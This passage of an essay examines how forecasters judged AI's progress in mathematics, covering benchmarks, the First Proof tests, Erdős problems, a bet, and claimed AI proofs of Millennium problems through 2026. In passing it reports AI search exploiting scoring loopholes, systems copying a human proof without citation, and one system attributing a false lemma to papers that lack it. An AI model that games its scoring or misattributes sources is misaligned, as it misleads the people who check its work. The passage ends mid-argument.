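There is only weak evidence that AI Digest's respondents did better than LEAP's experts because they followed AI closely and mostly expected it to advance fast. Within the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath than the rest, but their forecasts across the five benchmarks were no more accurate, and if anything slightly less. The presence of economists and policy specialists in LEAP's panel doesn't obviously explain its worse result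 either, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four professions.

The 25-point gap between the 2030 forecasts of LEAP's experts and those of the public suggests that knowledge of AI helped, but the experts' long-range forecasts were still inaccurate.

OpenAI's announcement of o3, made while AI Digest's survey was open, clearly affected the forecasts. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. If these percentages are proportions of the 40.7% score, the medians were roughly 28% and 45%. The earlier median was similar to the forecast of LEAP's experts. The survey's accurate overall figure of 40% combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high, so some of its accuracy was luck.

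The later group may also have overshot because they started from the 24% that OpenAI had reported for o3. The question resolved on Epoch AI's tests, where o3 scored 18.7%. That difference of about five points is roughly the size of their error, so they seem to have judged the coming year's improvement quite well but started from too high a score.

LEAP's participants had the opposite problem. Their starting point of 19% was right for the question, but it was lower than a score they might have read about six months earlier, so they could easily have thought progress had stalled. Some were not misled, including one who argued that o3 or o4-mini could already score well over 30% with enough computing power.

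Others expected slow progress for reasons that held up poorly. They thought that companies would run short of human-written mathematical text, that companies had little interest in mathematics, or that the fastest gains were over. Those who worried about text underestimated how much models could learn from their own attempts.

The 2025 comparison does not show that AI Digest's respondents were better forecasters than LEAP's experts, because it rests on one good answer. LEAP's experts missed by 9.7 points, which was an ordinary error by the standard of AI Digest's survey. Its respondents missed by an average of about 10 points across the four benchmarks that have percentage scores, even with the near-perfect FrontierMath forecast included.

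The larger difference is how far ahead the forecasts looked. AI Digest asked about a single year, so we don't know what its respondents would have predicted for 2027 or 2030. LEAP's experts expected scores to rise by 12 percentage points a year until the end of 2027 and by less than seven a year after that, although the record had risen from 2% to 19% in about five months. A forecast like that can look nearly right at first and later turn out to be years too late.

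One LEAP participant thought AI could plausibly repeat its progress on MATH and score 70–80% or more on FrontierMath by 2028. This was more accurate than most of the panel's reasoning, but the date was still too late. Todd, another participant, forecast 97% for 2030, close to the level AI reached in 2026. He says he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thinks he misjudged the size of early gains, since a rise from 2% to 4% is as large on a logarithmic scale as one from 10% to 20%.

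Optimists also made timing errors. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the AI Digest survey predicted in May 2025 that the record would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was reasonable. He says he read too much into o3 and wrongly assumed that a model able to do most graduate-level problems would solve nearly all of them. The faulty problems probably contributed too, because they may have put 75% out of reach for any model on the old version. His 50% forecast was off by only a few months.

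## Open research problems, the First Proof test and Daniel Litt's bet

It is harder to tell whether an AI system has solved an open problem than a FrontierMath problem, because nobody already knows the answer to an open problem. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrongly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand such problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers in which people had already solved the problems, and Weil deleted his post.

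A good literature search is useful, especially when the papers are old and use different terms, but it is not evidence that a model can prove something new.

AlphaEvolve's results that year were new but of a narrow kind. A typical target is the kissing number, the largest number of balls that can touch another ball of the same size without overlapping. Six coins fit around a seventh on a table, and twelve balls fit around a thirteenth in ordinary space. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 balls. A language model proposed changes to a program that generates arrangements, a second program scored the results, and AlphaEvolve kept the best versions to change further. This produced an arrangement of 593 balls, which anyone can check by calculating the distances between their centres.

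Tao and three colleagues chose the 67 problems on which they tried AlphaEvolve and wrote the programs that scored its answers. They had to write the programs carefully, because the search would otherwise find a loophole in the scoring instead of a better construction. Neither this work nor GPT-5's search showed whether a model could correctly prove a statement that had no published proof.

### First Proof's first round

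First Proof tests this with questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not yet published, so a model cannot look them up. For the first round, 11 mathematicians chose ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers, each with a proof of at most five pages. They posted the questions with encrypted answers on 5 February 2026 and revealed the answers about a week later. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before their authors solved them.

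Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* gives these results.

| Who tried | Problems apparently solved |
|---|---|
| Best public models, in the organisers' own tests | 2 |
| Public models, including groups of models that checked one another | 3 |
| OpenAI's internal model | 5 |
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia | 6, one of them disputed |
| OpenAI and Google together | up to 8 |

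The totals are approximate because they come from an informal consensus among experts who discussed the answers online, not from grading by the organisers. The organisers also could not verify how much people had helped. Google said nobody had intervened in its run, but the gap between three problems and eight could come from better unreleased models, better software around them, or undisclosed human help.

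Wrong answers were hard to recognise because models overstated the published results they cited or made a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not involved, said the models had solved perhaps eight problems but also produced thousands of pages of garbage. A mathematician who doesn't already know the answer would have to find the good proofs among the bad ones, and Lean was little help, since only one of the submitted solutions came with a Lean check.

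### The second round

The organisers ran the next test themselves, between March and June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with human proofs of up to eight pages. The organisers accepted only systems that relied on public models. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was tested on its own, while teams from Princeton, UCLA, and ETH Zurich with Aarhus University entered programs that called public models many times and checked their work. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them without human help.

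Thirty specialists then refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. Two or three judged each answer as they would a journal submission, and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The organisers counted an error as minor if the referee would trust an expert to fix it and would not need to see the correction. Poor writing or missing citations alone could not push a correct proof below "minor revisions".

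For seven of the ten problems, at least one system earned one of the top two ratings, which counted as a pass. For two more, the best answer needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the last, a geometry question by Larry Guth that had taken him about two weeks of part-time work as a postdoc. The best single system got six or seven problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

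One problem shows how uneven the answers were. It concerns several coins whose weights add up to 1, each of which lands heads with probability p. For which values of p is there always at least a probability p that the heads weigh p or more in total? The people who set the problem had proved that this holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to a partly solved conjecture from the 1980s.

The Zurich and Aarhus system missed that connection, but it proved the claim for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6, a case that appears to be new. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees passed this answer. UCLA's system based its answer to the same question on a false lemma, which it attributed to papers that do not contain it.

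The systems did best when a problem resembled something in the literature. Richard Schwartz had adapted his problem from his proof about how short a paper Möbius band can be, which settled a question that had been open for almost 50 years. He expected that a good graduate student who knew that proof could solve the new version fairly quickly, and that anyone else might need years. Three systems solved it by translating his argument, in places line by line and with his labels, and two of them never cited his paper. A journal would have treated this as plagiarism. On a problem about random heat flow, however, one system found a correct proof that impressed the referees and differed from the human team's, which had taken four to five weeks.

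The results may understate what the models could do. Before choosing the problems, the organisers tried them on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and none of the ten they kept had been solved. Even so, public models solved two or three problems in February and seven in June. The problems were different, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the June proofs could be longer and the grading was stricter.

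ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself cost $117 for all ten problems, while UCLA's system, which used the same model, cost $4,799. Abouzaid and colleagues found that such systems can outperform the model they are built on, but only at substantial expense.

Nature reported that the AI systems had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. That was a fair assessment of public models in June, but it did not reflect what AI companies had. OpenAI had used an internal model to settle a famous problem three weeks earlier.

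### Erdős problem 1196

That spring, AI had also solved an Erdős problem with an idea that surprised specialists. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, gave problem 1196 to ChatGPT in April 2026. Erdős had posed the problem 60 years earlier. It concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15.

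The conjecture concerns the sum of 1/(a log a) over all numbers a in a primitive set, where log is the natural logarithm. If every member of the set is larger than x, the sum is conjectured to be at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as x grows.

Earlier attempts began by restating the problem in terms of probability. ChatGPT worked directly with the whole numbers, but Tao pointed out that its proof contains a hidden link to probability. The idea is easiest to see in those terms, using a counter that starts on some number and keeps jumping to a multiple of the number it is on. After it visits 6, it can visit only multiples of 6, so it can never reach 10 or 15. In general, it can visit at most one member of a primitive set, so its chances of visiting the members cannot add up to more than 1.

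It is therefore enough to choose the jumps so that the counter's chance of visiting each number n is about 1/(n log n). Suppose that it jumps from m to mq, where q is a power of a prime p, with probability

(log p × log m) / (q × log²(mq))

For large m, these probabilities add up to about 1, as they should. Now suppose the chance of visiting m is 1/(m log m) for each number m from which the counter can jump to n. Multiplying by the jump probability gives log p/(n log² n) for each route, because mq = n. The chance of visiting n is then the sum over every prime power that divides n:

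(Σ log p) / (n log² n) = log n / (n log² n) = 1/(n log n)

The first step works because the logarithms of those primes add up to log n. For n = 12, the prime powers are 2, 4 and 3, and log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. So the pattern continues from smaller numbers to larger ones, and the conjecture follows after accounting for where the counter starts and for some small errors.

The argument uses no advanced mathematics, which may be why it surprised people who had worked on the problem. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared it to a chess opening that nobody had tried because of human taste and convention. Price chose the problem and ran ChatGPT. He and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, routinely ask the model to look for mistakes in its own proofs and try again. Barreto then used software from Math, Inc. to translate the proof into Lean, which verified it.

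This result was better than most of the earlier Erdős solutions, which mainly reused known techniques. But the question was fairly specialised, and less significant than those AI settled over the following months.

### The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

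A square grid is a good start. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs in total. Shrinking the spacing to 1/5 gives more pairs. Five steps along a grid line now cover one unit, and so do three steps across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge then has 12 others at distance 1, for about 6n pairs in a large grid. With a spacing of 1/√65, each has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

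Larger grids allow finer spacings with even more of these coincidences, but the number per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better, meaning that the largest number of pairs is n^(1+ε), where ε shrinks to zero as n grows. OpenAI's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, describes arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. However small δ is, these arrangements have more pairs than any grid with the same number of points once n is large enough.

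The proof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model. OpenAI said the model had worked autonomously. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The original argument did not give a value for δ, and mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

By July, people working with Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks small regions. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1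 everywhere, and the map from (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

The counterexample has three variables. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged also disproves the conjecture for any larger number, but the counterexample does not settle the two-variable case. Checking such an example involves calculating the determinant and finding two different inputs with the same output, which shows that the map has no inverse. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this one was extremely quick to verify, but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

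### OpenAI's October release

On 1 August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main questions had gone at least a decade without progress. It used an early version of its next model, for less than $2,000 per problem, and supplied proofs in Lean. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, lists some of the results, including work on the theory of quantum games and a disproof of a conjecture about infinite groups. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

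The next release partly addressed that complaint. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the release four days later.

| | Share of the 372 problems |
|---|---|
| Full solution, according to OpenAI | 63% |
| Solution of special cases only | 27% |
| Complete proof in Lean | 42% |
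| Solution is a counterexample | 21% |

If all the proofs are correct, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it attempted. OpenAI warned that proofs without Lean code could have mistakes, and by 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics.

People did very little of the mathematics. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that at $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders cannot check how much people contributed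 to the rest.

The release also exceeded a recent estimate of how long AI proofs could be. In May, Castelvecchi reported that models could write proofs of at most three or four pages. Thang Luong, who leads a reasoning team at Google DeepMind, thought that ten pages might come soon and that a hundred were beyond current models. Five months later, OpenAI's papers included a 62-page one that settled whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, and a 199-page one on the zeta function behind the Riemann hypothesis. Luong's forecast hadn't failed, because he was describing the models of the time and gave no date for a hundred pages, but anyone who had planned around his figures would have been badly out of date by the autumn.

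### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the October papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks in which every point needs a colour and each link has a rule under which the colour at one end fixes the colour at the other. If it is possible to satisfy every rule, you can easily find a way by trying each colour for one point and following the links.

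The difficulty comes when a few rules conflict. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a network in which you can satisfy 99% of the rules from one in which you can't satisfy even 1%. (NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge class of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method.) The conjecture also covers percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

This matters because it implies limits for many other problems. One is Max-Cut, where the aim is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, so computer scientists can stop looking for a fast method that does. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI also proved this kind of limit without relying on the conjecture.

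Human researchers were close behind on related questions. Dor Minzer, an MIT professor and leading expert on the conjecture, heard rumours of an AI proof on 11 September. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

The proof has been checked in Lean, but on the day after its release almost nobody understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. The paper cites earlier work without explaining why known obstacles don't apply. She also found that its central ingredient, a way of encoding information so that a simple test can detect errors, was completely new and unlike the codes specialists had been using.

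### Counterexamples and familiar techniques

A sceptic could reasonably have made two objections in July 2026. The first was that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which require one clever construction and no general theory. AlphaEvolve searches for constructions, and the unit distance and Jacobian results both refuted conjectures. The second was that AI mostly applies techniques from existing papers, as the First Proof systems did with Schwartz's paper. Castelvecchi wrote in May that this was still true of most AI results.

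The October figures are strong evidence against the first objection. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, and the rest are mostly general proofs. That count leaves out some results that also depend on finding one good object, such as the release's faster algorithm for multiplying large matrices. But no single example could prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard a whole class of problems is for every possible method.

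A result from November is an even clearer case. The determinant of a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have versions of both. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, and in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent. A proof has to rule out every short sequence, including those nobody has thought of. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released an AI proof of the conjecture on 23 November and that OpenAI released another later that day.

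The second objection is harder to test, because someone has to understand a proof before judging how original it is. The code in the Unique Games proof was new to Moshkovitz, and Aaronson describes the matrix method as completely different from earlier ones. But the 199-page paper on the zeta function describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Human mathematicians also get many of their best results by combining known methods, so the objection would be weak even if it applied to most of the 372.

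A third version of the objection is stronger. OpenAI's model failed to solve even part of more than 3,600 of the 4,000 problems it was given. Its successes are therefore the problems that happened to be within its reach, although many were famous and had been open for decades. Every problem was also a precise question that a person had already thought worth asking. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as answering such questions, and say they have no concrete way to test AI on that.

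### Daniel Litt's bet

In March 2025, Litt made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, about when AI would match the best human research. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*, gives the terms:

- The best AI models of March 2030 must be able to write number theory papers as good as those that *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, published in 2025.
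- They must do the research autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance.
- Each paper may use up to $100,000 of computing, with no adjustment for inflation. Litt explained that this was a rough estimate of what such a paper costs when a top mathematician writes it.
- Litt decides who has won.

Litt gave odds of three to one because he thought AI had a 25% chance of succeeding. He later clarified that the models must be able to do this repeatedly, but that an autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis before 2030 should be enough. He also said he would lean towards Besiroglu if the result was unclear.

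Less than a year later, Litt wrote in a February 2026 essay on his blog, "I now expect to lose this bet," as New Scientist's *Mathematics is undergoing the biggest change in its history* (2026) reports. He explained that he had misjudged what existing models could already do, let alone the next ones. First Proof had prompted him to write the essay, and he told Scientific American that the models had done better on the test than he expected.

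His explanation fits the First Proof results. A mathematician who tried the best public models that month would have seen them solve two or three of the ten problems, while the companies' own systems solved up to eight. Someone with an outdated picture of AI will predict dates that are too late, even if they are right about how fast it improves.

Other people made a similar mistake. A Manifold market about the bet stood at 63% at one point after the 2025 Olympiad, but one trader put the chance in single digits. The trader argued that public models made serious mistakes on any unusual question, and that writing 25 pages of original mathematics without an error would need a completely different approach.

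Even after changing his mind, Litt told Castelvecchi that he was relatively unimpressed by AI's results so far, but puzzled that systems with such wide knowledge and strong reasoning were not already making big discoveries. Nature printed his comments on 21 May, the day after OpenAI announced the unit distance result. Litt called that proof the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

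The October release suggests that AI may have met the terms more than three years early. The cost appears to be well within the $100,000 limit. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost $1,000, the top of Leech and colleagues' range, the total would be $4 million, or about $17,000 per full solution. Leech and colleagues also count 90 results on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems. If those 90 were the only results good enough for *Annals*, the cost would be about $44,000 each. These rough figures cover all of mathematics, not just number theory, and some of the hardest results took far more computing than the average.

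Quality is less certain. *Annals* would not publish a paper as hard to read as the Unique Games proof without heavy rewriting, and Litt could decide that a correct theorem in an unreadable paper does not meet the bet's standard for quality. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not settle the bet either, because a mathematician worked with the models that produced it.

Suppose that Litt does concede on the strength of the October results. His 25% covered five years, and the release came after 19 months. If the chance of success had been the same in every month, his forecast would have implied

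1 − (1 − 0.25)^(19/60) ≈ 9%

by then, or less if he expected AI to keep improving. A single outcome at those odds is weak evidence of caution, and Litt's 25% was hardly a dismissal of AI. His own account of the error is more informative, because he identified a specific mistake, and made that judgement eight months before the October results.

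## The Millennium Prize Problems and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private American foundation, offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, without using AI. Two more were solved in the autumn of 2026. The institute chose the problems long before anyone could tell which would suit AI, so it cannot have picked them to make AI look good.

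### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow by applying Newton's laws of motion to every small piece of the fluid. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth, with its speed and direction changing gradually from place to place, always stays smooth. It might instead "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. Real water can't move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would show that the equations stop describing real fluids in some extreme conditions.

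Ordinary exponential growth never becomes infinite, but faster growth can. Suppose a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. After t seconds,

y = 1/(1 − t)

so y reaches 10 after 0.9 seconds and 100 after 0.99, and has no value at all after one second. Something similar could happen in a fluid, because a whirlpool becomes thinner and spins faster as it stretches, and faster spinning can cause more stretching. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, works against this by evening out differences in speed. For about 90 years nobody knew whether viscosity always wins.

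The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two are that a fluid flow with no outside force always stays smooth, one for infinite space and one for a space that repeats at regular intervals. The other two are that a flow can break down in each of those settings, and they allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but they do so irregularly. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected their pattern to the zeta function:

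ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p, so the function contains information about all the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and asked where it equals zero. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to explain. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

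The zeros determine how far the primes stray from their average pattern. Near a large number x, about one number in log x is prime. Adding up those proportions gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate is never more than

√x × log x / (8π)

once x is above about 2,700. For a million, that limit is 550. A single zero off the line would eventually produce much larger errors. Mathematicians have also proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", so a proof settles all of those as well.

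### What forecasters expected

LEAP, the survey panel whose FrontierMath forecasts were too slow, asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. The survey ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert answered 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates.

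The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. For 2040, the most confident tenth gave at least 95% and the least confident tenth gave at most 10%.

People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. People with low forecasts mostly ignored his statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

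Many forecasters who gave low estimates thought language models could apply known techniques but not invent the new concepts these problems seemed to need. One questioned how, during training, anyone could score a model's attempts at mathematics beyond what experts can do. This is a serious difficulty for prose proofs, but much less of one for proofs in Lean.

AI researchers had given later dates. In 2024 AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed the field since 2016, questioned 1,580 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

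The 2023 survey had two similar questions. VentureBeat reported median forecasts of 27 years (2050) for long-standing unsolved problems "such as a Millennium Prize problem" and 22 years (2045) for theorems good enough for today's top mathematics journals. If Todd's figure is right, the researchers' date for a Millennium-type problem moved about four years later between the two surveys, while AI got much better at mathematics. Different people answered each time, so the shift may mean little.

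All these dates are uncertain because survey answers depend heavily on wording. Even the early estimates for AI that can do all human work varied in 2023, when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave a 10% chance by 2027 under one description and by 2037 under the other. The mathematics question is also imprecise. The unit distance conjecture had been open since 1946, so someone could argue that AI had already solved a long-standing problem in May 2026, without solving a Millennium Prize Problem.

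Metaculus forecasters were right about the near term. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 forecasters gave a median chance of 1% to a solution before July 2025, and no solution came. Longer-term forecasts did worse. In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance that the next Millennium problem to be solved would be solved by AI, in isinlor's (2020) *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* A smaller group of 61 expected the next solution, whether by AI or humans, in September 2031. The median date for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, from 21 forecasters.

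Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that as recently as July 2026 Metaculus forecast a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and that the forecast had moved to around 2035 just before the proof appeared. About a month before the proof, Terence Tao publicly estimated that people and AI would solve the problem together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese news report.

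A few people did expect something like this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Dan Mayland and the two-year rule

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave probabilities of 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He explained them in the Forecasting Research Institute interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

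Mayland read LEAP's question as counting a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. To count by the end of 2027, a solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025, only months after the survey. Mayland thought the chance of that was negligible, whatever AI could do. The wait can also be much longer than two years, as with the Poincaré conjecture, for which it was seven.

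For the later dates, he considered how often the problems had been solved in the past. He thought one every 25 years, the rate since the prize began, was too high, because the problems were about a century old on average by 2025 and only one had been solved. He was unsure how informative benchmark scores were. FrontierMath's hardest tier seemed closer to these problems than the Olympiad did, but still a long way off. He also kept in mind that tasks that are very hard for people can be easy for machines.

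Hassabis's remark influenced Mayland most. He had to judge whether it was hype, and he took it seriously enough to forecast 40% for 2030, twice the median for experts and superforecasters. He then imagined that his forecast had failed, asked why, and decided he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it.

A simple model shows how much the two-year rule alone can lower a forecast. Take someone who thinks in September 2025 that AI has a 30% chance of producing a proof by the end of 2030, with the same chance every month until it succeeds. Under the rule the proof must appear by the end of 2028, which leaves 3.3 years instead of 5.3:

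1 − (1 − 0.30)^(3.3/5.3) ≈ 20%

The same calculation for LEAP's other dates gives the following.

| By the end of | Chance of a proof | Chance of a proof old enough to count | LEAP experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 14% | 2% | 10% |
| 2030 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 2040 | 64% | 59% | 60% |

The rule removes most of the probability for 2027 and very little for 2040. The model matches the experts' medians for 2030 and 2040 surprisingly well, but their 10% for 2027 is five times what it would be if they had applied the rule. LEAP found that many forecasters who gave low probabilities mentioned the rule in their written reasons. The median expert apparently did not apply it fully, or hoped that AI's "substantial assistance" to someone else's solution would count sooner.

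A forecaster can therefore score well on this question for reasons unrelated to AI. Two years from September 2026 is September 2028, so LEAP's 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", even though AI produced a proof more than a year before the deadline. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), so lower is better. If the answer is "no", Mayland's 2% would score 0.0004 and the experts' 10% would score 0.01. Todd calls his 7% for December 2027 "woefully off", but if he was answering LEAP's question, his forecast will probably prove slightly too high.

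### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, as a paper and in Lean, that a smooth flow can blow up (OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026)). The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force pushes it while its energy stays finite. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

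This proves the two breakdown statements on the Clay Institute's list, either of which is enough to settle the prize problem. It does not show whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, which the other two statements address. The written paper also needs revision, since Bastounis and his colleagues found that it does not match the Lean proof.

On 1 September, OpenAI staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set an internal model, in training only since late August, to work on all six open problems. The effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 at once. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of the researchers. The agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after they started, and another model took 17 hours to formalise it in Lean.

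The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, more than 20 times as many as Anthropic's agents needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, and cost millions of dollars. The agents also tried the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, but solved neither. OpenAI says it will not claim the prize.

The rumours had a basis in the work of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic. They had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, summarises Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI began its project only after hearing about their work. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says he got no answer.

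OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its public release, but the company could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It also acknowledged that the pair were first to obtain their result on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

The dispute affects how much the proof shows about AI working alone. Even if the model saw none of the drafts, people at OpenAI chose to spend millions of dollars on the attempt because they had heard that such problems could now be solved. Most mathematicians who take up a famous open problem don't have that encouragement. But a rumour that a proof exists doesn't explain how to prove the result, so the agents still had to find a proof themselves.

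Hassabis's forecast looks good in hindsight. A year and a half from January 2025 is July 2026, and a solution to the problem he reportedly had in mind appeared that September, though from a different company than he had predicted.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced the second result on 20 November 2026, ten weeks after the first. He posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version that covers a family of functions similar to zeta. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. It was longer than the Fermat proof and shorter than the classification of finite simple groups.

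Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem. Mathematicians had known since about 1940 that a version of the hypothesis holds for certain curves, where the task is to count points instead of primes. Stepanov found a simpler way to do the counting. He built a polynomial that is zero at every point he wanted to count, and zero several times over, in the sense that (x − 3)² is zero twice at 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero m times at each of N points, then

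N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

and the more repeats there are, the tighter the limit on the number of points.

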